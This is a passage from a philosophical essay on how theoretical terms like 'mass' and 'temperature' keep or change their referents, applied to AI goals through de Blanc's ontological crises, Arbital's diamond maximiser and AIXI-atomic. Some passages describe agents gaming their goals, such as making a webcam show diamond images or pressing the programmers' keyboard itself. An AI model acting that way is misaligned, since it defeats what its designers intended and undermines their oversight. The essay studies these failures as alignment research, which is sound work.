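That is about four billionths of a gram. The increase belongs to the proper mass of the water as a whole, which may seem odd, since heating doesn't change the rest mass of a single electron or nucleus in it. The explanation is in the formula for proper mass that Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, derives from a body's energy $E$ and momentum $p$:

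$$m = \frac{1}{c}\sqrt{\frac{E^2}{c^2} - p^2}$$

Suppose two 1 kg bodies fly towards each other, each at 0.6 of the speed of light. Their momenta cancel, so $p = 0$ for the pair, but their energies add up to $2.5\,c^2$. The pair therefore has a proper mass of 2.5 kg, although the proper masses of the two bodies add up to only 2 kg. Hot water shows a smaller version of this effect, because its molecules move in all directions and their momenta cancel while their energies do not. So anything made of parts has two quantities where Field's argument has one. They are the proper mass of the whole and the sum of the rest masses of its particles, which a Newtonian had no reason to distinguish.

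Lastly, the machine could pour in another 100 g of water.

| Act | Relativistic mass, seen from the bench | Proper mass of the whole | Summed rest masses of the particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate to 0.6 of light speed | +0.25 kg | no change | no change |
| Heat by 80 °C | +3.7 × 10⁻¹² kg | +3.7 × 10⁻¹² kg | no change |
| Add 100 g of water | +0.1 kg | +0.1 kg | +0.1 kg |

Field's rule applies to statements, which are true or false. A goal is neither, but its success condition can be written as a statement, here "the mass of the water is greater than it was", so we can infer how the rule would extend to goals. Pouring in water counts as success because the condition is true on all three readings. Accelerating or heating the flask counts as neither success nor failure. If the machine had done nothing, the condition would be false on every reading, and the machine would have failed.

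The extension works less well if the goal is to maximize the mass. Suppose the machine can either add 100 g of water or accelerate the flask, but not both. Acceleration gives the greater mass on the relativistic reading (1.25 kg against 1.1 kg), but adding water does on the other two (1.1 kg against 1 kg). Field's rule makes "acceleration gives the greater mass" indeterminate, so the machine can't use it to choose. Someone has to add a rule for choosing, because the meaning of "mass" doesn't provide one.

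### Was "mass" determinate after all?

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977 that there is strong evidence that Newton's "mass" denoted proper mass. Rivadulla goes further and argues that relativity has only one mass. The formula above gives the same $m$ in every frame, so mass is a feature of the body in both Newton's theory and Einstein's, and the word has kept its referent. Speed increases a body's energy and momentum but not its mass. Rivadulla quotes a 1948 letter in which Einstein advised against speaking of the mass $M$ of a moving body, because it has no clear definition, and preferred to use only the rest mass.

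This is good evidence about what physicists mean by "mass" now, but weaker evidence about what Newtonians meant. Newtonians also believed premise 1, and physicists who avoid the name "relativistic mass" still use the quantity. They calculate a moving body's total energy, and that energy divided by $c^2$ is $M$. Field could restate his argument as a choice between mass and energy.

One way to test premise 4 is to count beliefs, as the description theory recommends. Fleisner (2012), in *La referencia del término de magnitud física "masa"*, draws up nine descriptions that physicists attach to "mass" in classical mechanics. Among them are that mass doesn't depend on a body's motion, that the masses of bodies add up, and that the total mass of an isolated system stays constant. With the formula for momentum, that makes four beliefs on which the candidates differ:

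| Newtonian belief | Relativistic mass | Proper mass of the whole | Summed rest masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | yes | no | no |
| The same in every frame | no | yes | yes |
| Masses of parts add up | yes | no | yes |
| Constant in an isolated system | yes | yes | no |

Summed rest masses fail the last test because nuclear reactions change them. If the four beliefs count equally, relativistic mass satisfies three and the others two, so "mass" referred to relativistic mass, contrary to Earman and Fine's verdict. If sameness in every frame counts double, all three candidates tie at three fifths of the weight. If it counts triple, relativistic mass drops to a half and the two kinds of proper mass tie at two thirds. No weight for that belief alone makes a single kind of proper mass the winner. A defender of proper mass can answer that Newtonians would have given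 up the formula for momentum before the idea that mass belongs to the body itself. They may have, but they never faced the choice, and even if they would have, that doesn't decide between the proper mass of the whole and the sum of the proper masses of its parts.

A causal description also fails to single out one quantity as mass. Nola's formula calls for a power and the circumstances in which it acts, and the obvious power of mass is resistance to acceleration. At high speed, though, that resistance depends on direction. Rivadulla gives the force needed as $\gamma^3 m a$ along the line of motion and $\gamma m a$ across it. For a body with a proper mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 of light speed, those are about 1.95 and 1.25 newtons for each metre per second squared, and neither matches the proper mass. The description picks out one number only if the circumstances include "at low speeds", but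 all the candidates agree there, so it still doesn't determine which one "mass" refers to.

### Kuhn, and whether reference changes

Thomas Kuhn concluded, more radically, that the word changed its referent when the theory changed. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he says that students learn "mass" together with Newton's second law, rather than from a definition. A teacher presents the law, that force equals mass times acceleration, as a description of how bodies move. Since the law helps to fix what the word refers to, scientists who replace the law also change what the word refers to. Kuhn accepts that a name can be a rigid designator in Kripke's sense, but only between such changes. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he insisted that we must not take Newtonian and Einsteinian mass to be the same, even at low speeds, where physicists measure them in the same way.

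If Kuhn is right, a Newtonian's instruction to increase the mass refers to something that relativity has no word for. A relativistic agent could still learn the older vocabulary, as one learns a foreign language, but it could not translate the instruction into its own terms. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* accepts that reference can change in this way, but argues that Kuhn and his allies have not conclusively shown that it does.

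Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, suggests why people disagree about whether a term keeps its referent when the theory changes. Suppose the coins in a bag weigh about 5 g each and 51 g together. We conclude that there are ten, because there can't be 10.2 coins. Similarly, if a word's possible referents are spread out like whole numbers, the word can keep its referent despite considerable error and a change of theory, but if they are packed together like points on a line, the slightest change in the description picks out something else. Norton thinks that realists see physics the first way and antirealists such as Kuhn see it the second way.

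For temperature, Norton's case is strong. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend had argued that statistical physics changed the meaning of the word, because it allows a body at a fixed temperature to gain and lose small amounts of energy at random, which the older thermodynamics did not. By the standard formula, the typical fluctuation for a litre of water at room temperature is about $7 \times 10^{-8}$ joules, enough to warm the water by $2 \times 10^{-11}$ °C. In both theories, one quantity determines whether two bodies in contact will stay as they are, and no other quantity is close enough to be mistaken for it. An instruction to keep a room at 20 °C therefore still referred to the same quantity after the theory changed.

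Norton treats mass in the same way. Both theories assign the Moon the same mass, to within barely measurable errors, and Norton takes this as enough to show that they refer to the same property. This is persuasive against Kuhn. But the coin example depends on ten having no alternative, and "mass" has alternative referents that are easy to overlook. Relativistic and proper mass are almost equal for the Moon but differ substantially for the flask moving at 0.6 of light speed, so agreement about the Moon can't show which of them "mass" referred to.

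Philip Kitcher rejects the assumption that a word must have the same referent, or the same set of partial referents, each time someone uses it, because what fixes the referent may differ between occasions. Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen when he described breathing the gas, but to nothing when he used the term as phlogiston theory defined it. A Newtonian using "mass" may likewise have referred to one quantity in one calculation and to another in the next. Critics reply that there is no reliable way to sort the uses. "Mass" supports their objection, since a physicist might weigh a ball and multiply the result by its velocity in a single line of working. A machine's goal adds a further difficulty, because an engineer writes the word once and the machine uses it thousands of times, in situations the engineer never considered.

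### Reference within a limited range

In Field's example, the word at least had something to refer to. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories whose central terms, he argued, referred to nothing. They included the theories of caloric, phlogiston and the luminiferous ether, a medium that physicists thought carried light. Laudan was arguing against realism, the view that a theory's success is good evidence that it is roughly true and that its terms refer. For a designer the worry is practical, because a goal stated over the ether in 1880 would have relied on some of the best physics available, and nobody could have checked it against the theory of 1905.

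*How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025) proposes a test for whether a term refers, which scientists can apply before they have the next theory. It starts from Psillos's causal descriptivism and adds that both the cause of the phenomena and the theory's core description of it must lie within the range of conditions over which the theory gives accurate predictions. When Ernest Rutherford found that some particles fired at metal foil bounced back, he inferred that each atom has a small, heavy, positively charged nucleus. His measurements covered those properties, so "nucleus" referred. He also modelled the nucleus as a point, but his particles had too little energy to reveal its inner structure, so that assumption does not help fix the referent.

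Scientists can sometimes estimate the range in advance. Galileo treated the acceleration $g$ of a falling body as constant. Rivat suggests adding every correction that the law's principles allow, each with an unknown coefficient:

$$g\left(1 + a_1\frac{z}{z_0} + a_2\left(\frac{z}{z_0}\right)^2 + \dots\right)$$

where $z$ is the height of the body and $z_0$ is an unknown height at which the law breaks down. If the coefficients are around 1, measurements near the ground give a rough value for $z_0$. It turns out to be the radius of the Earth, though one doesn't need to know that in order to use the method.

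Rivat's examples come from gravity and particle physics, but the method seems to carry over to "mass". A cautious Newtonian could have written momentum as

$$p = mv\left(1 + a\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^2 + \dots\right)$$

leaving out odd powers because the direction of motion shouldn't matter. Suppose the uncorrected formula was known to hold to one part in a million for bodies moving at 50 km/s, roughly the speed of Mercury. With $a$ near 1, $v_0$ must then be at least 50,000 km/s. (Relativity gives $a = 1/2$ and $v_0 = c$, about 300,000 km/s.) The Newtonian would have had no idea what happens at $v_0$, but would have had good grounds for trusting the word "mass" when applied to planets and none for trusting it at 180,000 km/s, the speed of the flask.

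Within the range, the conflict in Field's argument disappears. To within the theory's accuracy, momentum is mass times velocity and mass is the same in every frame, so one quantity fits both beliefs. A follower of Field might say that this only hides the indeterminacy, since proper and relativistic mass both exist at low speeds and it is still indeterminate which one "mass" refers to. Rivat can answer that a coarse quantity is also real, just as atoms are real although they consist of smaller things. As long as the machine stays within the range, its behavior won't depend on who is right.

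The term "ether" fails Rivat's test. Its core description included a structure of fine particles that passed light along mechanically, and nobody could probe light at distances small enough to check that. "Light wave" passes, because interference patterns gave good evidence that light behaves as a wave at larger distances. Psillos, by contrast, held that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. The disagreement matters for some goals and not others. Someone told to damp the vibrations of the ether in a room could do it by drawing the curtains, whether Rivat or Psillos is right. Someone told to bring a ship to rest in the ether could not do it even if Psillos is right, because the electromagnetic field is not a medium in which a ship can be at rest.

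Rivat's account takes a term's core description as given and uses it to judge whether the term refers. On this account, "phlogiston" fails to refer because its theory made untested claims about what leaves a burning body. But Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that some central terms of the theory can be regarded as referring, since it got part of the causal structure right. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth (2011)* uses a theorem to reach a related result. If two theories both succeed in some domain, then under certain conditions the expressions responsible for the older theory's success correspond, in that domain, to expressions of the newer one. This correspondence gives the older terms a kind of indirect reference, which, like reference on Rivat's account, is limited to the domain where both theories work.

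Beyond that domain, Rivat advises assuming that a term has no referent until there is evidence that it has one. For the flask moving at 0.6 times the speed of light, a Newtonian's "mass" would therefore have no referent, whereas Field would give it several partial referents. The acceleration is not a success on either view.

A theory's range of validity is limited by precision as well as speed. The molecules in hot water move at only about 600 metres a second, far below any speed at which Newtonian mechanics fails. But heating water in a kettle increases its mass by less than four parts in a trillion, and Newtonian mechanics, which predicts no change, isn't accurate to that level. So a goal that rewards any increase in mass, however small, can fall outside the theory's range even on a kitchen stove. If the goal required an increase of at least a gram, heating would have to supply $9 \times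 10^{13}$ joules, about as much as a 20-kiloton bomb releases, and that much energy would destroy the flask.

A goal to maximize a quantity is the most likely to leave the range, because it gives the machine a reason to push conditions further from those in which people learned the word. Since the factor $\gamma$ has no upper limit, a machine that interprets "mass" as relativistic mass would keep accelerating the flask until its energy ran out, while one that interprets it as proper mass would not accelerate the flask at all.

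## Agents that replace the model their goal was written in

An agent that replaces its world model halfway through a task still has the goal its designers wrote in terms of the old model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent has to know what its goal refers to before it can choose its next action, whereas physicists who gave up Newton's theory could go on using the word "mass" and leave others to argue about what it had referred to.

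De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics this goal is easy to state in terms of atoms, because their average kinetic energy $\overline{K}$ determines the temperature:

$$T = \frac{2\overline{K}}{3k_B}$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts energy into temperature. The agent then moves to a quantum model. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and the new model may not mention them at all, so the agent has nothing to average over.

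Engineers might patch the goal by telling the agent which quantum states to count as atoms, but the formula would still give wrong temperatures for some materials. According to quantum theory, the atoms in a crystal keep moving even at absolute zero. In diamond, whose atoms are light and tightly bound, they move so much that the formula gives a temperature above 400 °C however cold the diamond is. If someone left a diamond in a room at 20 °C, the agent would try to cool it and never reach its target. This doesn't affect Norton's argument that the word "temperature" kept its referent. But the designers gave the agent a formula instead of the word, and the formula is accurate only where classical physics is.

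### De Blanc's translation method

An agent that replaces its old model $O_0$ with a new model $O_1$ has a utility function $U$ over the states of $O_0$ and needs one over the states of $O_1$. De Blanc proposes a map $\varphi$ from new states to old ones. The agent evaluates a new state by translating it into the old terms and looking up its old utility, so the new utility function is $U \circ \varphi$. Because a new state may not match any single old state, $\varphi$ gives a probability for each old state.

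The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action $x$, the model moves to another state with probabilities given by a matrix $T^x$, and the agent receives an observation with probabilities given by a matrix $A$. De Blanc wants $\varphi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are the same except for the labels, $\varphi$ should match the labels up, and if they are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so.

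To find such a map, de Blanc introduces a second one, $\varphi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones. (Despite the notation, it need not be an exact inverse.) The two maps should allow either model to stand in for the other. For example, the agent can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, making the prediction there and translating the result back. De Blanc chooses the pair of maps that makes the total error of such predictions as small as possible:

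$$\sum_{x} D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi\big) + \sum_{x} D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi\, T_1^x \varphi^{-1}\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1}\big)$$

The two terms containing $A_0$ and $A_1$ compare what the models predict the agent will observe. They follow de Blanc's verbal description because the printed formula applies both maps to each observation matrix, which the matrices' dimensions don't allow. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. For a column with true probabilities $p_i$ and approximate probabilities $q_i$, it is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree, and grows as the approximation gives less probability to what happens.

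### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements, ten times. The best result for $\varphi$ was:

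| $\varphi$ | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map in the other direction was:

| $\varphi^{-1}$ | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
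| New square 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New square 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New square 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New square 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column of $\varphi$ maps one of the five new squares to the four old ones. The middle square, for instance, maps to the old second or third square with about equal probability.

For example, an error arises when the agent steps right from the middle square, which takes it to the new fourth square. In the old model it starts on the second or third square, so the step takes it to the third or fourth. Translating back gives the new third square a probability of 14 percent, the fourth 36 percent and the fifth 50 percent. The true outcome gets 36 percent, which adds $\ln(1/0.36) \approx 1.02$ to the total. No pair of maps can bring the total to zero, because a model with four squares can't fully reproduce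 one with five.

The original goal carries over exactly. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, and multiplying them by $\varphi$ gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc regards this as the intuitive answer, but admits that one might, "stretching plausibility a bit", have the agent stop a square short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

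Now suppose that the goal had been to stand on the third square. The old utilities are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the same multiplication gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\varphi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.496 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The agent will go to the fourth square and treat the third as about half as good. The third square from the left was next to the right end in the old corridor but isn't in the new one, and the matrix gives more weight to the square next to the right end. If the designer chose the third square because there is a charger two steps from the left-hand door, the agent will miss the charger.

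Each column of $\varphi$ shows which old squares a new square most resembles. The new fourth square is one step from the right end, like the old third square, but three steps from the left end instead of two. It gets full weight because no other old square resembles it more closely. The new third square, in the middle, is as far from the left end as the old third square and as far from the right end as the old second square, so its weight is split between them. The third column of $\varphi^{-1}$ instead shows which new squares best replace the old third square, with 0.283 for the new third square and 0.715 for the fourth. Using these weights preserves the order of preference, but makes the new third square worth about 40 percent as much as the fourth instead of 50 percent.

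The agent already knows the whole layout, so 0.496 is also not the probability of some fact it could check. Its situation is more like that of Newton's "mass", which on Field's view partially denoted two quantities. How the agent discovered the fifth square might settle the matter. For example, if it had miscounted only near the right-hand end, the third square from the left would still be the one it had always called the third. But de Blanc's method doesn't use this history, because it compares only the two finished models.

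### Limits of the method

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones. The search found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves, and different pairs can give different goals. The method also assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations never change, so it doesn't cover an agent that gets a new thermometer. De Blanc leaves continuous models for future work, so the method can't yet handle the temperature goal that motivated it. It is also infeasible for large models. A model of 100 atoms, each of which can be in any of ten places, has $10^{100}$ states, and a map between two models of that size would have $10^{200}$ entries.

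Readers raised other doubts in a forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought it premature to look for an algorithm, because choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric, and wondered whether this would make an agent behave erratically when it changed models. The total is symmetric, since swapping the old and new models leaves it unchanged, but the choice of divergence does affect the result. The divergence becomes infinite if a translated prediction gives zero probability to something that happens, so, given this $\varphi$, the old third square has to keep some weight on the new third square. A measure with a smaller penalty might have put all the weight on the fourth.

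*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a more recent definition that avoids approximation. In it, an ontology describes each item as a list of numbers, and a linear ontology translation is a linear function that turns each item's new list into its old one exactly. If such a function exists, any goal that is a weighted sum of the old numbers carries over without loss. But the definition assumes that someone already knows how both ontologies describe the same items, whereas de Blanc's agent has to work that out.

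### The diamond maximiser

The best-known version of the problem has a goal that seems much more precise than a position in a corridor. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers how to write a program that, with unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, and the program's score is the number of such atoms. This definition avoids the difficulty of describing complicated human values, and the question is whether the rest of the problem is then easy.

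Arbital distinguishes two obstacles, unknown substrate and unknown representation. With an unknown substrate, the designers do not know what diamond is ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but something unknown may lie beneath quarks. With an unknown representation, the designers know exactly what diamond is but cannot find it in the agent's model.

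AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, shows how bad unknown representation can be. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations in response to its actions. In the notation of Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, a history $h$ of actions and observations has the prior probability

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{q\ \text{reproduces}\ h} 2^{-|q|}$$

where $|q|$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal, though no real computer could run it.

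The AIXI formula weights a program only by its length and whether it reproduces the history, regardless of what happens inside it. A successful program may well contain a detailed simulation of a diamond, but nobody knows in what format. Only the actions and observations have a known meaning, so the designers cannot identify which part of a program represents a diamond. They could reward AIXI for images of diamonds on its webcam, but it would then arrange for the webcam to show such images.

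Arbital's next example restricts the agent to hypotheses that its designers can read. An imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic considers only universes made of classical atoms, in a format where the number 6 marks each carbon atom and a list gives the atoms bound to it. The program can easily count diamond by looking for sixes bound to four other sixes. But the real universe is quantum-mechanical, and none of the agent's hypotheses are. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its webcam. It will therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. It isn't obvious how the agent would attempt this, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

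Allowing quantum hypotheses doesn't help if the counter looks only for classical atoms and returns zero when it finds none. Let $c$ be the probability that the agent still gives to classical universes. The expected amount of diamond from an action $a$ is

$$c \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{diamond} \mid \text{classical}, a] + (1-c) \cdot 0$$

Suppose $c$ is one in a trillion. A plan that makes a million tonnes of real diamond scores zero if it does nothing in the classical universes, so the agent will prefer any plan that might add a single gram there. Making $c$ smaller doesn't change which plan scores highest, because $c$ multiplies every plan's score. Arbital describes the agent as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

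### Describing diamond instead of coding it

Hibbard suggests writing the goal as a description and having the agent find what matches it in its learned model. In one of his examples, the environment has three yes-or-no variables, and the agent can observe two of them. Its goal is to make one of its actions equal to "the environment variable that is not observed". Once the agent has learned a model of the environment, the description fits exactly one variable. Hibbard also lets the agent overwrite its own observations, and proves that it will choose not to. The environment makes a random change about once in a hundred steps, so an agent that overwrote its observations would lose track of the unobserved variable and score worse.

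This is an advantage over rewarding observations, and de Blanc wanted something similar. But it depends on the description fitting exactly one thing, as in the description theory of reference. Hibbard accepts that the description may fit no variable or several, and that the match may change as the agent learns. If the designers installed a sensor for the third variable, the description would no longer fit anything, even though the variable still existed.

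Rebinding means attaching the terms of an old goal to items in a new model. According to Arbital, agents will probably need to do this long before they discover new physics. A realistic agent can't simulate every atom, so it will think about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. It will also reorganise its model whenever it finds a more efficient way to represent something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also links ontological crises to limited computing power, because an agent with this limit has to rely mostly on its less accurate models, and the things it values may not appear in the more accurate ones.

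The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a toy case of unknown representation. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Scientists who know none of this see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of time steps. By chance alone, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of time steps, but this happens a hundred times as often. The scientists call whatever travels between the sensors a "glider" and train a model to predict the readings. Unknown to them, the model simulates the cells and has no variable for gliders.

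ARC proposes searching the model for an explanation of the surplus, which is that the five cells sometimes appear and nothing blocks them. To tell whether a glider caused a new pair of readings, one checks whether those events occurred in the model. For diamond, one would look for whatever explains why hardness, sparkle and high refraction tend to occur together.

ARC raises a difficulty that is especially serious for a diamond maximiser. The explanation may include how gliders normally form. A glider that comes from a "glider gun", a pattern that produces them one after another, would then count as an anomaly. Similarly, an explanation based on natural diamonds might include their formation deep in the Earth, and every diamond the agent made would then be an anomaly. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider itself rather than whatever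 made it, but is unsure whether this will work.

### Carbon-14 and the programmers

An agent that learns nuclear physics might rebind "carbon atom" to "atom whose nucleus has six protons". This seemingly commonsense definition counts carbon-14 as carbon, which the old goal left unspecified. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 nuclei have eight, so the atom is heavier, though it forms the same chemical bonds. Arbital treats carbon-14 as a borderline case, comparable to whether a chimpanzee counts as a person.

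*How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* makes a similar argument about carbon-13, which has one more neutron than carbon-12. Suppose designers train an agent only on carbon-12 and other elements, and reward it only for carbon-12 diamonds. When the agent meets carbon-13, it could treat the new atoms like carbon-12 or like any other element, and both policies fit the training data perfectly. The essay concludes that no formula can solve the problem, and that any method that gives an answer relies on an unstated assumption. De Blanc's method assumes that states which behave alike should be equally valuable. That assumption is reasonable for a jeweller, but not for someone who wants isotopically pure diamond for an instrument.

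The essay bases the answer on considerations outside the goal itself. If the diamonds are for wedding rings, carbon-13 will do. An agent that also values beauty has no reason to reject carbon-13, but one obsessed with purity might. A designer may also have views about how the agent should extend its goals. Sometimes the training sample helps settle the question more than the essay allows. About one carbon atom in ninety on Earth is carbon-13, so a sample of natural diamonds would have contained both carbon-12 and carbon-13, and Kripke's account would favour counting both. The sample would have contained practically no carbon-14, and a designer who wanted the diamonds to last would exclude it because half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

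Some borderline cases will hardly matter. Carbon-14 needs more neutrons than carbon-12, so an agent building carbon atoms from scratch to maximise their number would have no reason to make it. The danger is greater when a borderline case takes fewer resources to make than the ordinary one, because a maximiser will then make little else.

When a goal fits several things in the new model, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers which one they meant, instead of pursuing a weighted mixture of them as it would under de Blanc's matrix. In the corridor, the agent would ask which square the designer meant. But the agent also has to identify its programmers in the new model. If its designers defined a programmer as a certain arrangement of classical atoms, the agent will find no programmers in a quantum universe. They could instead define the programmers' answer as whatever arrives from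 a particular keyboard. That definition would still apply after any change of physics, but the agent could satisfy it by pressing the keys itself.

### Would the crisis happen?

A critic in the forum discussions that followed de Blanc's paper doubted that such an agent would have a crisis. If designers write an agent's prior and its utility function in the same terms, the agent can't abandon those terms. As it gets new evidence, it will either become more and more confused or build a model of the evidence from the old terms, and its utility function will still apply in both cases.

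This is correct. AIXI-atomic, for example, never has a crisis because it goes on counting classical carbon atoms. But the critic also granted that the utility function may stop corresponding to reality in the way its designers intended, which is the reference failure at issue. De Blanc's practical suggestion fits the critic's picture too. An agent could start with a probability distribution over many ontologies. Its programmers would write the goal in one of them, and a program would translate it into the others before the agent was switched on. The agent would then never replace its model, but the translation would be just as hard.

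The same critic thought it unlikely that anyone would build an agent this way, and argued that ordinary generalisation comes first, because an agent has to apply its goal to new situations long before it revises its physics. An agent that does this well will probably cope with a new ontology too. Comments published with Arbital's article make a similar argument. If the agent learned what a programmer is from experience, it can learn it again under a new theory, and its idea of what programmers are made of will probably change along with its beliefs about physics. On this view, the difficulty comes from the toy problem, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the code.

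Stuart Armstrong, who works on extending an AI system's concepts to new situations, agrees in episode 18 of the podcast *AXRP* (2022) that the two problems lie on a continuum, from whether a car in a new colour is still a car to a change of ontology. He thinks old concepts in physics usually have only one real successor, and he counts inertial mass among these, which Field would dispute. "Temperature", however, has two successors, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of warmth, and an agent told to keep people warm could follow either.

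An agent that succeeds at the easy end of the continuum may still fail at the hard end. Armstrong gives the example of an AI system trained on pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. As long as the faces and the words agree, the system can perform well even if nothing determines which of the two its goal is about. Good performance in ordinary cases is evidence about a later crisis only if the quantities that the new model will distinguish already varied separately in those cases.

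The Tartu thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for many problems of differing difficulty, including changes in how finely a model divides the world. Relearning from experience may work quite well when the new model is finer, because the old examples are still available. But relearning does not help if the goal points to a fixed place in the old model, because the agent can reorganise its model without encountering anything new.

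The critics are therefore right that designers shouldn't write "diamond" into the code as a structure of classical atoms, and Arbital agrees. They also have a good case that an agent that learned the concept would usually recover it. People who learned quantum mechanics kept the concept of temperature, but they could do so because the new theory still contained a quantity that played the same role. A model that an agent learns for itself may contain no such quantity, and two models can predict the same readings while dividing up the world differently.

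## Rival interpretations of the same evidence, and when they must agree

When two models make the same predictions, the readings can't show which one an agent has. Some philosophers argue for a stronger conclusion about people, that everything a speaker says and does fits several accounts of what their words refer to, and that nothing settles which account is right. If they are right, every word has the problem Field found in "mass".

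### Quine's rabbit and Putnam's cats

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagines a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one means pointing at the others. The linguist could try to find out whether the word means a rabbit or a part of one by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must already know which of the speaker's expressions means "the same as". Someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that expression as "part of the same animal as", and the speaker's answers will still fit. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

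The same can be done with words for quantities. Suppose the speakers have thermometers and a word for what thermometers measure. The linguist could translate it as "temperature", or as "coldness", meaning one divided by the absolute temperature, as long as the linguist also translates the speakers' word for "more" as "less". Either way, the speakers are right about which of two rooms is warmer. In the qua problem, a single act of pointing leaves several candidates for what a word refers to. Quine goes further and claims that nothing the speakers say afterwards narrows the candidates to one.

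Putnam reached a similar result with model theory, the branch of logic that studies the ways of assigning referents to the words of a language. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, illustrates the argument with a world of three objects and a theory of three sentences: "Ajax is a cat", "Betty is a cat" and "Chad is not a cat". Let Chad be a cherry. Now keep the sentences and move every referent along by one:

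| Expression | Usual referent | Permuted referent |
|---|---|---|
| "Ajax" | Ajax | Betty |
| "Betty" | Betty | Chad |
| "Chad" | Chad | Ajax |
| "is a cat" | Ajax and Betty | Betty and Chad |

"Ajax is a cat" is now about Betty, and it is still true because "is a cat" now applies to Betty. "Betty is a cat" is true because the expression also applies to Chad the cherry, and "Chad is not a cat" is true because it no longer applies to Ajax. In general, if $\pi$ is the rule that moves the objects around, $t$ the usual referent of a name and $R$ the set of things a predicate usually applies to, then

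$$\pi(t) \in \pi(R) \iff t \in R$$

so every sentence keeps its truth value. Adding more sentences to the theory doesn't help, because the same rule can reinterpret those too. Putnam did not conclude that "cat" might refer to cherries. He used the argument against a kind of realist who, he thought, had no way of excluding the extra interpretations.

### Causes and eligible referents

An obvious reply is that cats cause people to say "cat" and cherries do not. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, because it adds sentences containing the word "causes", and a permutation can reinterpret that word along with everything else. Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, thinks this begs the question, because the realist claims that causation itself fixes the referent, not the word "causation". For example, the room controller's wiring helps determine what `room_temp` tracks even if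 the program never mentions wires.

Devitt came to think that the causal reply was still incomplete. The word "cat" also stands in some causal relation to dogs, so one could define a rival relation, reference\*, that links "cat" to dogs and the name of Devitt's cat, Nana, to a neighbour's dog, Fido. On Devitt's account, reference is special because it explains what people do. A woman who sees Nana and thinks "I love that cat" strokes Nana and not Fido. And if she acts on a correct belief about how to get something she wants, she gets what her word for it refers to.

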